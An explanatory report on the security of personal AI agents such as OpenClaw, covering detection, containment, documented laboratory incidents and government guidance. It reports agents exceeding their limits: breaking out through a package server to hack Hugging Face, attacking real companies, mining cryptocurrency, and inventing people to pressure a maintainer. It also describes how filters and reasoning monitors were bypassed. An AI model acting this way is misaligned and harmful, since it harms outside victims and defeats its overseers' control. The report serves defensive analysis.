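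Detection depended heavily on timing. One simulated agent opened a connection for about five seconds out of every ten, and the detector noticed it in only 15 of 40 scans at random moments. A scheduled check run by an agent on a laptop would be much harder to catch. If the check takes one minute and runs every half hour, a scan at a random moment would coincide with it about one time in 30. Canale and Soulis intend companies to scan once an hour. If the scan and the check both run at fixed times, the scan might catch the check every hour or never.

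The detector also missed an agent inside WSL 2, a Linux system that runs within Windows. Gruber and Hilgert describe WSL 2 as the recommended way to install OpenClaw on Windows, so the detector could miss an agent that an employee installed by following the instructions.

Microsoft has since added automatic discovery of local agents to its security software. It detects agents from a list of known products, which Canale and Soulis report includes OpenClaw, so it would probably miss a script that an employee wrote at home. Canale and Soulis did not test Microsoft's system against their own.

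### How common are unapproved agents at work?

Surveys of unapproved AI use at work give very different answers, and most of them ask about AI tools in general. Hale reported in June that two-thirds of workers use unapproved tools (*New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools*, 2026), and in October that half do so every month (*Companies are bringing in more AI than ever*, 2026). But Claims Journal reported that almost one in ten UK workers have used a tool that their employer bans or would disapprove of (*UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds*, 2026).

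Part of the gap may come from the wording, since an employer might not object to a tool that nobody has approved. People may also hide their use from a survey, as they do from their managers. In a 2025 study of 48,000 people by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, which Canale and Soulis cite, 61% of employees said they had avoided revealing when they used AI.

Canale and Soulis cite more direct evidence from a Snyk study of nearly 10,000 software developers' environments. It found that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server, a program that gives an agent extra tools. Snyk also estimates that security teams see roughly a third of the AI software their organisations have. That estimate comes from Snyk's own customers, and developers install far more of this software than most staff do. Neither figure shows how many employees have an agent that runs by itself at night. Canale and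 Soulis propose a field study to measure unapproved agents, which their laptop experiment could not do.

### Recognising an agent from its traffic

An observer can record the size, direction and timing of each packet even without decrypting the traffic. A model's reply arrives as a stream of packets, and their timing depends partly on which model wrote the reply and how long it is.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, trained a classifier on network traffic patterns. It was 97.7% accurate, averaged across the models, at identifying which of ten models had replied, and 76.7% accurate at identifying which of six kinds of request the user had made. For groups of agents working together, it identified which of ten tasks they were doing with up to 90.7% accuracy. The researchers list internet providers among the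 possible observers.

These error rates don't apply directly to a home network. The classifier received only AI traffic, with known start and end points for each exchange, and always chose from a fixed list. It didn't have to distinguish an agent's connection from a video call or a software update.

That decision is harder because agents produce so little of a household's traffic. Suppose a better-suited classifier recognised 90% of an agent's connections and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. If the agent made 144 connections a day and everything else in the home made 10,000, the classifier would flag about 130 of the agent's connections and 100 others, so more than four in ten of its alerts would be wrong.

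Another study, *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), tried to identify individual agents from encrypted traffic. According to Canale and Soulis, it reached an F1 score of 0.866, where 1 would mean no missed cases or false alarms. The study treats this ability as a threat because someone who can tell which agents a person uses, and watches for long enough, may also infer sensitive facts about that person.

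### The cost to privacy

Monitoring a personal agent closely also exposes its owner's private life. A transcript that shows how a stranger's email misled the agent also contains the other emails it read around the same time. The Cloud Security Alliance warned that OpenClaw kept full conversations indefinitely unless the owner set up log rotation, which left more private data for a thief to steal. Sending copies of the logs to another company keeps the agent from altering or deleting the evidence, but it also gives that company the household's email.

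OpenClaw's audit ledger avoids much of this by leaving out content. It also replaces the identifiers in message records with codes, although the key that links the codes to real accounts is in the same database. Because the ledger leaves out content, an owner can't use it to discover a false term date in the agent's notes. A list of outside addresses, like the one OpenShell keeps, could reveal the stranger's server without storing anybody's letters, but it might also show that the agent had looked up a clinic.

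Monitoring at work can reveal more than an employer needs to know. Canale and Soulis designed their detector to ignore prompts and file contents, but they acknowledge that its hourly results form a timeline of when each person uses an agent. Under European data protection law, employers must tell staff about such monitoring and limit what they collect. French companies with at least 50 employees must also consult the works council before they introduce it. Canale and Soulis's detector shows employees a notice when it finds an unapproved agent, whereas Microsoft's guidance for its own discovery scans states that "end users are not notified or affected".

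These rules are hardest to reconcile with security when the employee owns the laptop. Software that could find an agent reading the company's mail could also find the employee's private programs, and perhaps those of a partner who shares the computer. An employer can avoid that intrusion by monitoring the work mailbox instead, but will then see only what the agent does there.

Home users who run the agent in a separate account or on a spare computer can log every program it runs and every connection it makes without recording the rest of the household's browsing. The agent's transcripts will still contain whatever the family lets it read.

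## How well do isolation and outbound filtering hold, even in well-defended organisations?

Running the school-calendar agent on a spare computer makes logging easier and also means that a misled run can't open the tax returns on the family laptop. Microsoft's advice to prioritise containment and recovery relies on barriers like this. Better evidence of how well they hold emerged in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that models under test had acted against outside systems. All three have security staff and keep detailed logs, which hardly any household does.

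### Five ways to contain an agent

Running the agent on a separate computer keeps it away from the owner's files. A virtual machine does much the same in software by simulating a computer with its own operating system. A program inside has to break out of the simulation before it can reach the real machine. A container uses fewer resources, but it normally shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape.

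An owner who moves the agent to a spare computer, a virtual machine or a container still has to decide what the agent may send over the network. An outbound filter can restrict it to a list of allowed destinations. The owner can also keep credentials in a vault, a separate program that adds them to outgoing requests, much as OpenClaw's gateway does with protected values.

| Design | What it protects | What it leaves open |
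|---|---|---|
| Separate computer | Files on the owner's main machine | Connected accounts and other devices on the home network |
| Virtual machine | Files on the host, unless the simulation has a flaw | Connected accounts and any shared folders |
| Container | Files on the host, unless the kernel or the settings have a flaw | Connected accounts and any shared folders |
| List of allowed destinations | Data that would go to unknown servers | Data that leaves through a permitted service |
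| Credentials in a vault | The passwords and keys themselves | Misuse of an account while the agent may use it |

### How data leaves by a permitted route

Suppose the owner runs the agent in a virtual machine, keeps the mail password in a vault, and sets the filter to allow connections only to the model provider, the mail server and the school's website. A stranger then uses an email to persuade the agent to collect passport scans from old messages and hand them over.

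1. The agent tries to upload the scans to the stranger's server. The filter blocks the connection because the server is not on the list.
2. The agent tries email instead, and asks the mail tool to send the scans to the stranger's address.
3. The vault adds the password, as it does for every message from this account.
4. The filter finds the mail server on its list and lets the connection through.
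5. The mail service delivers the message.

The virtual machine and the filter both worked as designed, but the virtual machine made no difference because the scans were in the mailbox, and the filter checked only where the connection went. The owner could close this route by limiting what the agent can do, such as by giving it read-only access to mail, restricting it to a short list of recipients, or requiring approval before it sends a message to a new address. Read-only access is enough for the school-calendar check, which never has to send mail, but an assistant that answers letters needs one of the other rules.

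Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tested both parts of this example on four agents in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. Only NemoClaw, NVIDIA's protective wrapper around OpenClaw, stopped the agent from fetching arbitrary web addresses, but all four sent messages to people they had no authority to contact.

### Containers depend on their settings

Containers are the most common of these barriers in personal agents, and they have had many flaws. Of the 470 OpenClaw advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues sorted, 39 concerned the container boundary. Of those 39, 2 were critical and 14 were high in severity, together 41%. The gateway had far more advisories, but a similar share (45%) were high or critical.

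Suwansathit and colleagues trace the container problems to the decision not to build enforcement of the isolation into OpenClaw itself. Its strength therefore depended on how someone had configured Docker or a similar program. Some of the most important settings, such as which folders the container could open and which network it joined, came from the agent's own tool calls, so a misled model could weaken the container meant to confine it.

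Commercial developers have made similar mistakes. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* describes how IBM researchers tested two proprietary agent products in 2025. One, a bug-fixing assistant, ran in a container in the company's cloud. The testers got the container to open a remote-control connection to their own server. From inside the container, they could reach cloud storage holding copies of customers' code.

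The other product let customers build their own agents. Its containers had no limits on outbound traffic and few limits on the requests programs could make to the operating system. They also kept data between sessions, so one customer might have been able to read data left by another. When the testers asked for code that would open an outbound connection, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe but still wrote and ran it.

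The bug-fixing assistant's developers had assumed their cloud was secure enough because it already hosted other applications. The cloud's monitoring did not flag the testers' activity because the traffic came from a trusted internal service. The tests covered only two products and predate most of the security work of 2026, but they show that formal reviews and a company cloud don't guarantee a working outbound filter.

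### Products built for isolation

Pirch and colleagues compared OpenClaw with three alternatives in May 2026. IronClaw is a security-focused rewrite, Nanobot's code is small enough for a person to review, and NemoClaw runs unmodified OpenClaw inside a restricted container with its own network filter. The attacker was either someone allowed to message the agent or the author of a skill. A monitor in the operating system's kernel recorded whether each attack reached its goal, and an attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

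| Agent | All attacks that worked | Attacks on the sandbox | Fetching any web address | Messaging outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 of 16 | 5 of 5 | Worked | Worked |
| NemoClaw | 11 of 16 | 1 of 5 | Blocked | Worked |
| IronClaw | 7 of 12 | 1 of 5 | Worked | Worked |
| Nanobot | 7 of 15 | 0 of 5 | Worked | Worked |

The totals leave out attacks that did not apply to an agent, often because it lacked the relevant feature. They make NemoClaw look worse than it would be for most home users, because three of its 11 failures involved one user reaching another user's data, which hardly matters if only one person uses the agent. NemoClaw protected stored credentials, its settings and its program files, all of which OpenClaw exposed. NemoClaw did not protect its log files, so an attacker could still have altered the evidence of an attack.

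Nanobot's perfect score against sandbox attacks depends on a sandbox that works only on Linux and is off by default. Pirch and colleagues turned it on but otherwise used the recommended defaults wherever possible. Most of the attacks, some of them reworded, also worked on IronClaw when the researchers replaced the original model with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 2.5, so a better model evidently did not make up for the missing barriers.

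NanoClaw, which was not in this comparison, runs every agent in a container. According to NanoClaw, the container is the main security boundary, and an agent can open only the folders its owner has shared with it. Cohen (2026) announced in *NanoClaw Adopts OneCLI Agent Vault* that a vault would also hold the agents' keys. OneCLI, which makes the vault, describes its benefit in *NanoClaw Now Uses Agent Vault as Its Default Credential Layer* as limiting the damage when an agent's bad decisions involve outside services, and calls this "a narrower claim than most security tooling makes".

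The vault works through a proxy setting that some programs ignore. According to NanoClaw's own warning, a compromised agent could use such a program to send data anywhere, bypassing the vault, its approvals and its records. An optional lockdown prevents this by leaving the container no route to the internet except through the vault. If the owner has turned on the lockdown but NanoClaw can't establish it, the agent won't start. The lockdown is off by default because it breaks any tool that needs a direct connection. Without it, containers have normal outbound access, according to NanoClaw.

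Someone who installs NanoClaw for its isolation gets protection for the computer's files, but network access stays unrestricted until they change a setting. OpenClaw's sandbox blocks commands from reaching the network, but it is also off by default. Both projects' developers left the most restrictive setting off, presumably because ordinary tasks fail with it.

Isolation also doesn't stop attackers from planting false memories in an agent. The emails that did this to OpenClaw worked almost as well on NanoClaw, because the memory file was inside NanoClaw's container, where the agent was supposed to write it.

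NanoClaw can also run inside Docker Sandboxes, which put a small virtual machine around each agent. Docker says the virtual machine would still confine an agent that escaped its container through an unknown flaw. That follows from the design, but Docker sells the product and offers no test results. Cloudflare's Moltworker runs OpenClaw in a container on Cloudflare's servers instead of in the owner's home. A misled agent there can't attack a family laptop or home network, but it can still misuse every account the owner connects.

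### OpenAI's package server

OpenAI's evaluation environment was much better defended than any of these products. In July 2026 the company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access.

The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them contact an internal server that supplied approved packages and could reach the internet to fetch new ones. The agents found flaws in the server, some previously unknown, and made it pass on their requests. As with the mail account, data left through a service that the filter had to allow.

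Once online, the agents searched for the test's answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems and used login tokens that users had accidentally made public. Between July 11 and 13 they ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

There had been warnings for weeks:

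- **May 26.** Agents reached the internet through the package server. Around then an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and saw that agents were leaving each other messages on the server.
- **June 27.** A monitoring tool reported scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not need to stop.
- **July 5.** After the agents' heavy use had crashed the server, staff found that somebody had gained administrator rights over it. They took it offline, removed the shared password and rebuilt it.
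- **July 7.** Cyber tests resumed. The agents were online again the next day.
- **July 19.** An alert about unusual use of the server's credentials led to a full investigation. OpenAI connected it to Hugging Face on July 20.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on June 27 and staff responded, but they did not understand what it meant. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or its importance, although another team had seen agents use it in May. Fifty-five days passed between the first unintended internet access and the discovery that Hugging Face was a victim.

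Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous agent, but did not know whose agent it was. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

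OpenAI then stopped the evaluation, rebuilt the compromised systems and removed the package server from that research environment. It now requires virtual machines for high-risk code, with separate network limits on the sandbox and the surrounding cluster, and is adding controls to stop a program from changing its own limits. Another model monitors the agents' written reasoning and pages staff about severe cases. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

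OpenAI says this monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is weak evidence, because the company improved the monitor after studying the same incident. Monitoring alone also would not have changed the staff's decision on June 27 to let the test continue despite an alert.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. These runs affected three organisations, one of them a security company.

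Irregular, an outside partner of Anthropic, built the tests, which asked Claude to find a hidden text on a practice computer. The prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, so Claude had no barrier to break. In four runs, Claude attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another run, it published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so it was available.

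Anthropic began the review on July 23, stopped all its cyber tests that day and had identified the three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic could reach had noticed anything. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

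Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, but after a longer investigation, Anthropic (2026) withdrew part of that explanation. Claude had repeatedly stated in its reasoning that the internet was simulated, but it tended to dismiss good evidence that the internet was real. When the researchers replayed parts of the package case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

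Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Cyber tests now run without internet access by default, and someone must verify this before each test begins. Partners must state in the prompt what the model may attack, and confirm that the task has a solution. In Anthropic's internal tests, a classifier also checks for escape attempts and blocks the action before it runs.

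Anthropic tested several monitors on the old transcripts. The new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but one type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the malicious package because it accepted the model's insistence that everything was simulated. If a company depends on another model to review its agents, the reviewer may therefore make the same mistake as the agent.

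### The UK test and the Alibaba firewall

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving the agents internet access. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in what works out at 9 of its 43 runs. In the worst case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer.

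AISI did not limit which sites the agents could contact in this evaluation, although it already did so in all its other evaluations. No agent broke out of the sandbox. The behaviour began on July 25, and on July 28 the institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. Meanwhile, the maintainer had refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

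AISI is adding finer network controls to its hacking exercises, along with monitoring that can block an action during a run. It also checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

The other case occurred during model training, not a hacking test. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes training ROME, a model for software tasks, on Alibaba's cloud. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged the training servers for probing the internal network and producing traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a wrong setting or an outside attacker. When the alerts recurred, they compared the times with the training records and found that the model's tool calls had caused the alerts.

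In one episode, the model opened a connection from a training server to an outside address, which could have let someone at that address control the server. A firewall that blocks only incoming traffic can't prevent this, because the connection starts inside the network. The model had also used the company's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. Its tasks didn't call for the connection or the mining.

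The researchers then created training examples in which the agent handles risky situations safely. They do not describe any change to the network rules, or say how many episodes there were or how long it took to find the cause. The case is valuable because nobody had asked the model to attack anything, but the account is short and the logs are not public.

| Case | Barrier that failed or was missing | Who noticed | How fast |
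|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A permitted server had flaws and its own internet access | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's monitoring | OpenAI's decisive alert came 8 days after the break-in began |
| Anthropic | A partner's test environment was open to the internet by mistake | Anthropic, by searching old records | About three months or more, and seven for the January case |
| AISI | Internet access was open by choice, with no limits on destinations | AISI's general monitoring | Within 3 days, then an hour to stop |
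| Alibaba | Training servers could open outside connections | Alibaba Cloud's firewall | Not reported |

These accounts come mainly from the organisations whose barriers failed. OpenAI's account has had the most outside scrutiny so far. The security company CrowdStrike helped check its findings, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate review of the models' behaviour.

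### A fair comparison with a personal agent

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had told strong models to hack something and had switched off safeguards that customers normally get, so these incidents don't show that an agent on a home laptop is about to break into Hugging Face. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the model's tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with a commercial product's instructions and surrounding software. Anthropic found that the filters on its public Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents.

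But a personal agent may lack some of that protection. OpenClaw supplies its own instructions and software, so OpenAI's hundredfold reduction may not apply to it. Filters on a provider's servers should still work, but an owner who runs an open-weight model at home doesn't have them.

More ordinary tasks also led to this behaviour. On May 8, two months before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet to complete. The task referred to files on Google Drive, which the agent couldn't open without internet access. The agent tried to break into the package server to get them, and failed.

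All three sets of hacking tests also included unsolvable or badly blocked tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Some of Anthropic's agents could not reach their practice target. AISI had misconfigured some of its prompts, but at least one of its agents misbehaved even when its task was solvable.

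Personal agents often encounter blocked tasks. When the Pilates class in Melbourne was full, the agent removed a stranger from the waiting list. That was far less serious than anything in the laboratory reports, but an agent on an ordinary laptop would not have to escape from anything to do worse, because it already has the internet access that OpenAI's agents had to break a server to get.

### Prevention or repair?

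The barriers did stop some attempts. On July 9 an agent at OpenAI gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to go online directly, but the outbound rules blocked it. It got out only after finding a way through the package server. Hugging Face's permissions prevented another agent from reading a cluster's stored secrets. When Anthropic checked recent internal tests that used its own sandbox, it found that models had exploited some settings but found no case of a model breaking through to outside systems.

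Barriers that hold are rarely reported, so a collection of incidents makes barriers look weaker than they are. Anthropic's six runs were about one in 23,500 of those it first reviewed. That rate is hard to interpret because it isn't clear how many of the other runs had an open connection or gave the agent a reason to use one.

In the disclosed cases, though, the organisations mostly detected and repaired failures after they happened. Even their detection was patchy, because Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did and Anthropic checked only after reading about OpenAI's incident. Their clearest advantage over a home user was their ability to respond. AISI could stop every run within an hour, and OpenAI could rebuild a whole cluster. Anthropic could search seven-month-old transcripts and warn the victims, whereas OpenClaw's audit ledger keeps entries for 30 days.

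## What have governments told people and organisations to do?

Most official advice on AI agents is for organisations, which often have staff who can stop an agent or search old logs. A few agencies, mostly in Asia, have also written advice for people who run an agent at home. Nearly all of the official advice is voluntary. The strictest measures are Chinese notices to state bodies, known only from press reports.

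### China's restrictions and subsidies

In early March 2026, Chinese government agencies and state-owned firms, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. The notices varied in strictness, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's reporting. Some banned certain employees from installing the software on office computers and on personal phones that used the company's network. Others required only prior approval. Several recipients had to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal. One person said the ban also covered the families of military personnel, which would extend it to private homes.

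Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and two Chinese authorities did not immediately answer its questions. Reuters could not immediately verify the story (Parashuraman, 2026, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*). The exact scope of the restrictions is therefore uncertain, but some restriction is plausible because Chinese agencies published several warnings that month.

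The public warnings also covered ordinary users. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* summarises the rules from the industry ministry's vulnerability database. Under these rules, users should run the latest official version with as few permissions as possible. They should not deploy it from an administrator account, install skills that require passwords, or turn off log auditing. According to the database, connecting a messaging app could also give excessive power to read, change and delete files. OpenClaw's owners mostly talk to the agent through such apps, so this warning applies to normal use.

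On March 22, China's national computer emergency team and an industry association issued fuller guidance. According to CGTN (2026), they advised ordinary users to install OpenClaw on a dedicated device, in a virtual machine or in a container, and to keep private data out of it. They also asked cloud companies to assess and harden the servers they rent out. The request to cloud companies could matter more than the advice to users, since most of the exposed agents found in February scans were on rented servers.

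According to an official alert described in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026), OpenClaw's default settings leave many systems open to any outside address without a login. This claim is wrong for an ordinary installation but closer to the truth for container images and badly configured proxies.

Local governments were meanwhile offering companies money to build on the same software. Shenzhen's Longgang district proposed subsidies of up to 2 million yuan ($289,000) for OpenClaw applications, and other cities announced similar schemes. Caixin Global's *Tech Brief March 12 MIIT Warns of Security Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) adds that the National Supercomputing Internet, a state-backed computing platform, offered each OpenClaw user 10 million free tokens. Those tokens would cover about two days of OpenClaw's default scheduled checks if each check sent 100,000 tokens,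 which is OpenClaw's estimate for a full conversation history.

The notices protect data on state computers, while the subsidies are meant to help companies develop products, so the two policies conflict less than they seem to. But the subsidies may also put more agents on home computers, where the notices mostly don't apply.

### Singapore's conditions

*Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), published on May 14 by Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, explains how to use OpenClaw more safely. It draws on the experience of seven organisations: the government technology agency GovTech, the Cyber Security Agency (CSA), the ride-hailing company Grab, Microsoft, Tencent, and two smaller technology firms, AIDX and Stability Solutions. Tencent has a commercial interest in people using such agents because it sells OpenClaw products, and the study cites one of its testing tools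 as an example.

IMDA advises against using OpenClaw for financial transactions or sensitive personal data. Its other recommendations are more specific than most official advice:

- Use several agents with narrow jobs, such as one for the calendar and another for coding, so that a misled agent can reach less.
- Keep the off switch, outbound rules and logging on a system that the agent cannot change.
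- Send outbound requests through a proxy that can inspect them, because a simple list of allowed addresses is not enough.
- Give the agent placeholder credentials, and have another program insert the real ones.
- Attempt forbidden actions before deployment. For example, ask the agent to "clean up the folder" and check that it shows a preview and waits for approval before deleting anything.
- Move the logs out of the temporary folder, which the computer clears when it restarts.

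Outbound filters can let stolen passport scans leave through a permitted mail server. The inspecting proxy can stop this, but only if somebody writes a rule that recognises such a message. IMDA also wants software to enforce approvals, rather than relying on a prompt alone, because a model can lose an instruction, as Summer Yue's agent apparently did with the one about her inbox.

IMDA advises against leaving an agent unsupervised for extended periods, especially if it can run commands or access accounts. This conflicts with how people normally use OpenClaw. To follow the advice, an owner with the default settings would have to switch off the Proactive check at bedtime or remove most of the agent's tools.

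IMDA is also more cautious about containers than the Chinese guidance, warning that they may not isolate an agent well enough by themselves. It gives the same warning about virtual machines, although its reason, a shared kernel, applies only to containers.

Two weeks later, CSA's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) condensed the study into separate lists for individuals and organisations. Individuals should keep OpenClaw off devices that hold sensitive data, run it under a low-privilege account, install only trusted skills, require approval for irreversible actions and update promptly. Only the list for organisations includes the outbound proxy, lasting logs and rebuilding after a compromise. CSA presumably thought these measures too difficult for most households, but they would do the most to contain or repair the damage if an agent went wrong overnight.

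### Advice in other countries

On May 1, six security agencies from Australia, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand released joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026; announced in CISA, 2026). It is for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and covers agents in general. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent or could be dropped. For security architecture, they refer readers to existing work by NIST, the US standards institute.

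The guidance also recommends that an agent stop and ask a person when it is unsure. In OpenClaw's isolated background runs, the software instead tells the model to finish the work alone.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) summarised the joint text for organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. On August 20, after the summer's laboratory incidents, the NCSC published interim advice that recommends sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance to replace this advice was still in development. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them* describes the intended readers as people who design and operate systems in companies and public bodies, which leaves out families who run an agent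 on a laptop.

Australia went further in August, when ASD responded to the Melbourne gym case with a notice that lists individuals and families among its readers. It advises them to limit agents to low-risk tasks and to have a person review and approve what the agent does, particularly when it deals with other people's services. ASD also warned organisations with online services that agents might find and exploit flaws in those services, and promised more guidance for individuals. Thailand's government response team, ThaiCERT, had already warned personal users on February 25, in *OpenClaw* (2026).

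Data protection authorities mostly address organisations because data protection law mostly applies to them. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by Spain's data protection agency (AEPD), is for organisations that process personal data. It followed a shorter analysis by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, according to *Spain Issues Comprehensive Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026). Its main demands, as summarised in Letslaw's *AEPD Guidance on the Use of Agentic AI*, are that an organisation define and document how autonomous its agent is, limit what the agent remembers, and set a date for deleting records. The guidance also includes a "rule of 2" against combining uncontrolled input, sensitive data and automatic action. An agent doing a routine email check on a home laptop combines all three.

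| Text | Does it address home users? | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese notices, March | Military families, according to one source | No installation, or prior approval | Reportedly binding on recipients |
| Chinese guidance, March 22 | Yes | An isolated installation without private data | Advice |
| IMDA and CSA, May | Yes | Limited access, approvals and updates | Advice |
| Joint guidance of five countries, May 1 | No | Low-risk tasks only | Advice |
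| NCSC, August 20 | No | Sandboxing, oversight and limited access | Interim advice |
| ASD, August 11 | Yes | Low-risk tasks and human review | Advice |
| AEPD, February | No | Documented autonomy, limited memory | Guidance on applying binding law |

### Who answers for the harm?

The law does not treat an agent as a person, so a person or organisation has to be responsible for what it does. None of these texts settles who is responsible when an agent on a private computer harms a stranger. The joint guidance tells organisations to define legal accountability in their own policies, but a household has no such policy, and a company's policy does not bind the people its agent harms.

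The owner is usually the easiest person to pursue, because they chose the software, gave it access and left it running. In many countries, the injured person would have to show that the owner was careless, not just that the agent caused harm. Ignoring official advice, even though it isn't binding, could then make it harder for the owner to claim they took reasonable care. The owner is less likely to be criminally liable if the agent broke into something unasked, since hacking laws usually require intent. Courts have not yet decided how most of these rules apply to agents.

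OpenClaw's developers release the software for free under the MIT licence, which offers no warranty and disclaims liability. A stranger who never accepted the licence may not be bound by it, but would still have to prove that the developers owed them a duty and breached it. The developers could reply that they had documented the risky defaults and that the owner chose to keep them.

A model provider supplied the model that picked the harmful step, but not the instructions, tools or access. It would be hard to prove that the model was at fault, particularly with an agent like MJ Rathbun, whose operator switched between models from several companies. The joint guidance warns that, even within one organisation, scattered logs and opaque reasoning can make it hard to find which component caused an error.

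The case is clearest against whoever wrote a malicious skill, because they meant to do harm, but they may be hard to trace.

### Free software under EU law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires products with digital elements to have secure default settings. It covers software supplied as part of a commercial activity, but not free software that nobody makes money from. A middle category, "open-source software stewards", covers organisations that support free software intended for commercial use but don't sell it themselves. Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with authorities. They must also report flaws that attackers are exploiting, to the extent that they take part in development. They don't have to meet the product requirements, and authorities cannot fine them under the Act.

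The OpenClaw Foundation would probably count as a steward, though this depends on how it is funded and what it sells. If it is a steward, leaving the sandbox off by default would not breach the Act. A company that sold a product built on OpenClaw in the EU would be a manufacturer and would be responsible for the product's default settings. The reporting duties began on September 11, 2026, but the product requirements do not apply until December 11, 2027.

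The EU's new product liability rules make a similar distinction by excluding free software supplied outside a commercial activity. From December 9, 2026, they treat other software as a product, so someone harmed by a defect can claim without proving that the maker was careless. The rules cover injury, damaged property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. If a defective agent deleted a family's photographs, the family might have a claim against the maker of a paid agent but not against the developers of a free, non-commercial one.

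The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also exempts purely personal or household activity, which probably includes an agent sorting its owner's mail. The exemption probably doesn't cover an agent publishing a blog post about a named stranger, because the EU's highest court has ruled that publishing personal data on the open internet goes beyond household activity.

### The Spanish notification

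On September 14, 2026, Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) announced that it had received its first notification of a data breach carried out with an AI agent. According to *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, the agent looked for weaknesses in generic files and logged in successfully. It then searched the application on its own for more flaws, which let it open invoices and change personal data.

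According to AEPD, an outsider used the agent as a tool, apparently with a well-known language model. This was not a case of a personal agent exceeding its instructions. The details come from the organisation that was attacked, and AEPD still had to analyse them. The agency cautions that the use of this model does not mean anyone compromised its provider, and that one notification cannot establish a trend.

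The case shows that European law requires the organisation responsible for the data to report such an event. The same duty would apply if somebody's home agent had broken in unasked. The agency would then learn that an agent was involved only if the organisation could tell, which is hard when the agent has used a valid login.

### Ban it, set conditions or change the defaults?

Banning agents from work machines is simple to explain and requires no technical skill from employees. The case for a ban is strongest at a bank or ministry, where misleading an agent just once could expose many other people's data. In *Beware of Agentic AI Security Risks* (2026), the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) tells its users not to install OpenClaw or its variants on any machine connected to the campus network. It also forbids them from using such tools to process any personal data, which rules out most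 of what a personal assistant does.

The main objection to the notices is that people may keep using agents out of sight, perhaps by connecting a work mailbox to an agent at home. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China told Bloomberg that people were adopting such tools faster than even China's fast-moving regulators could keep up. No one has published a count of OpenClaw installations on Chinese office computers before and after the notices.

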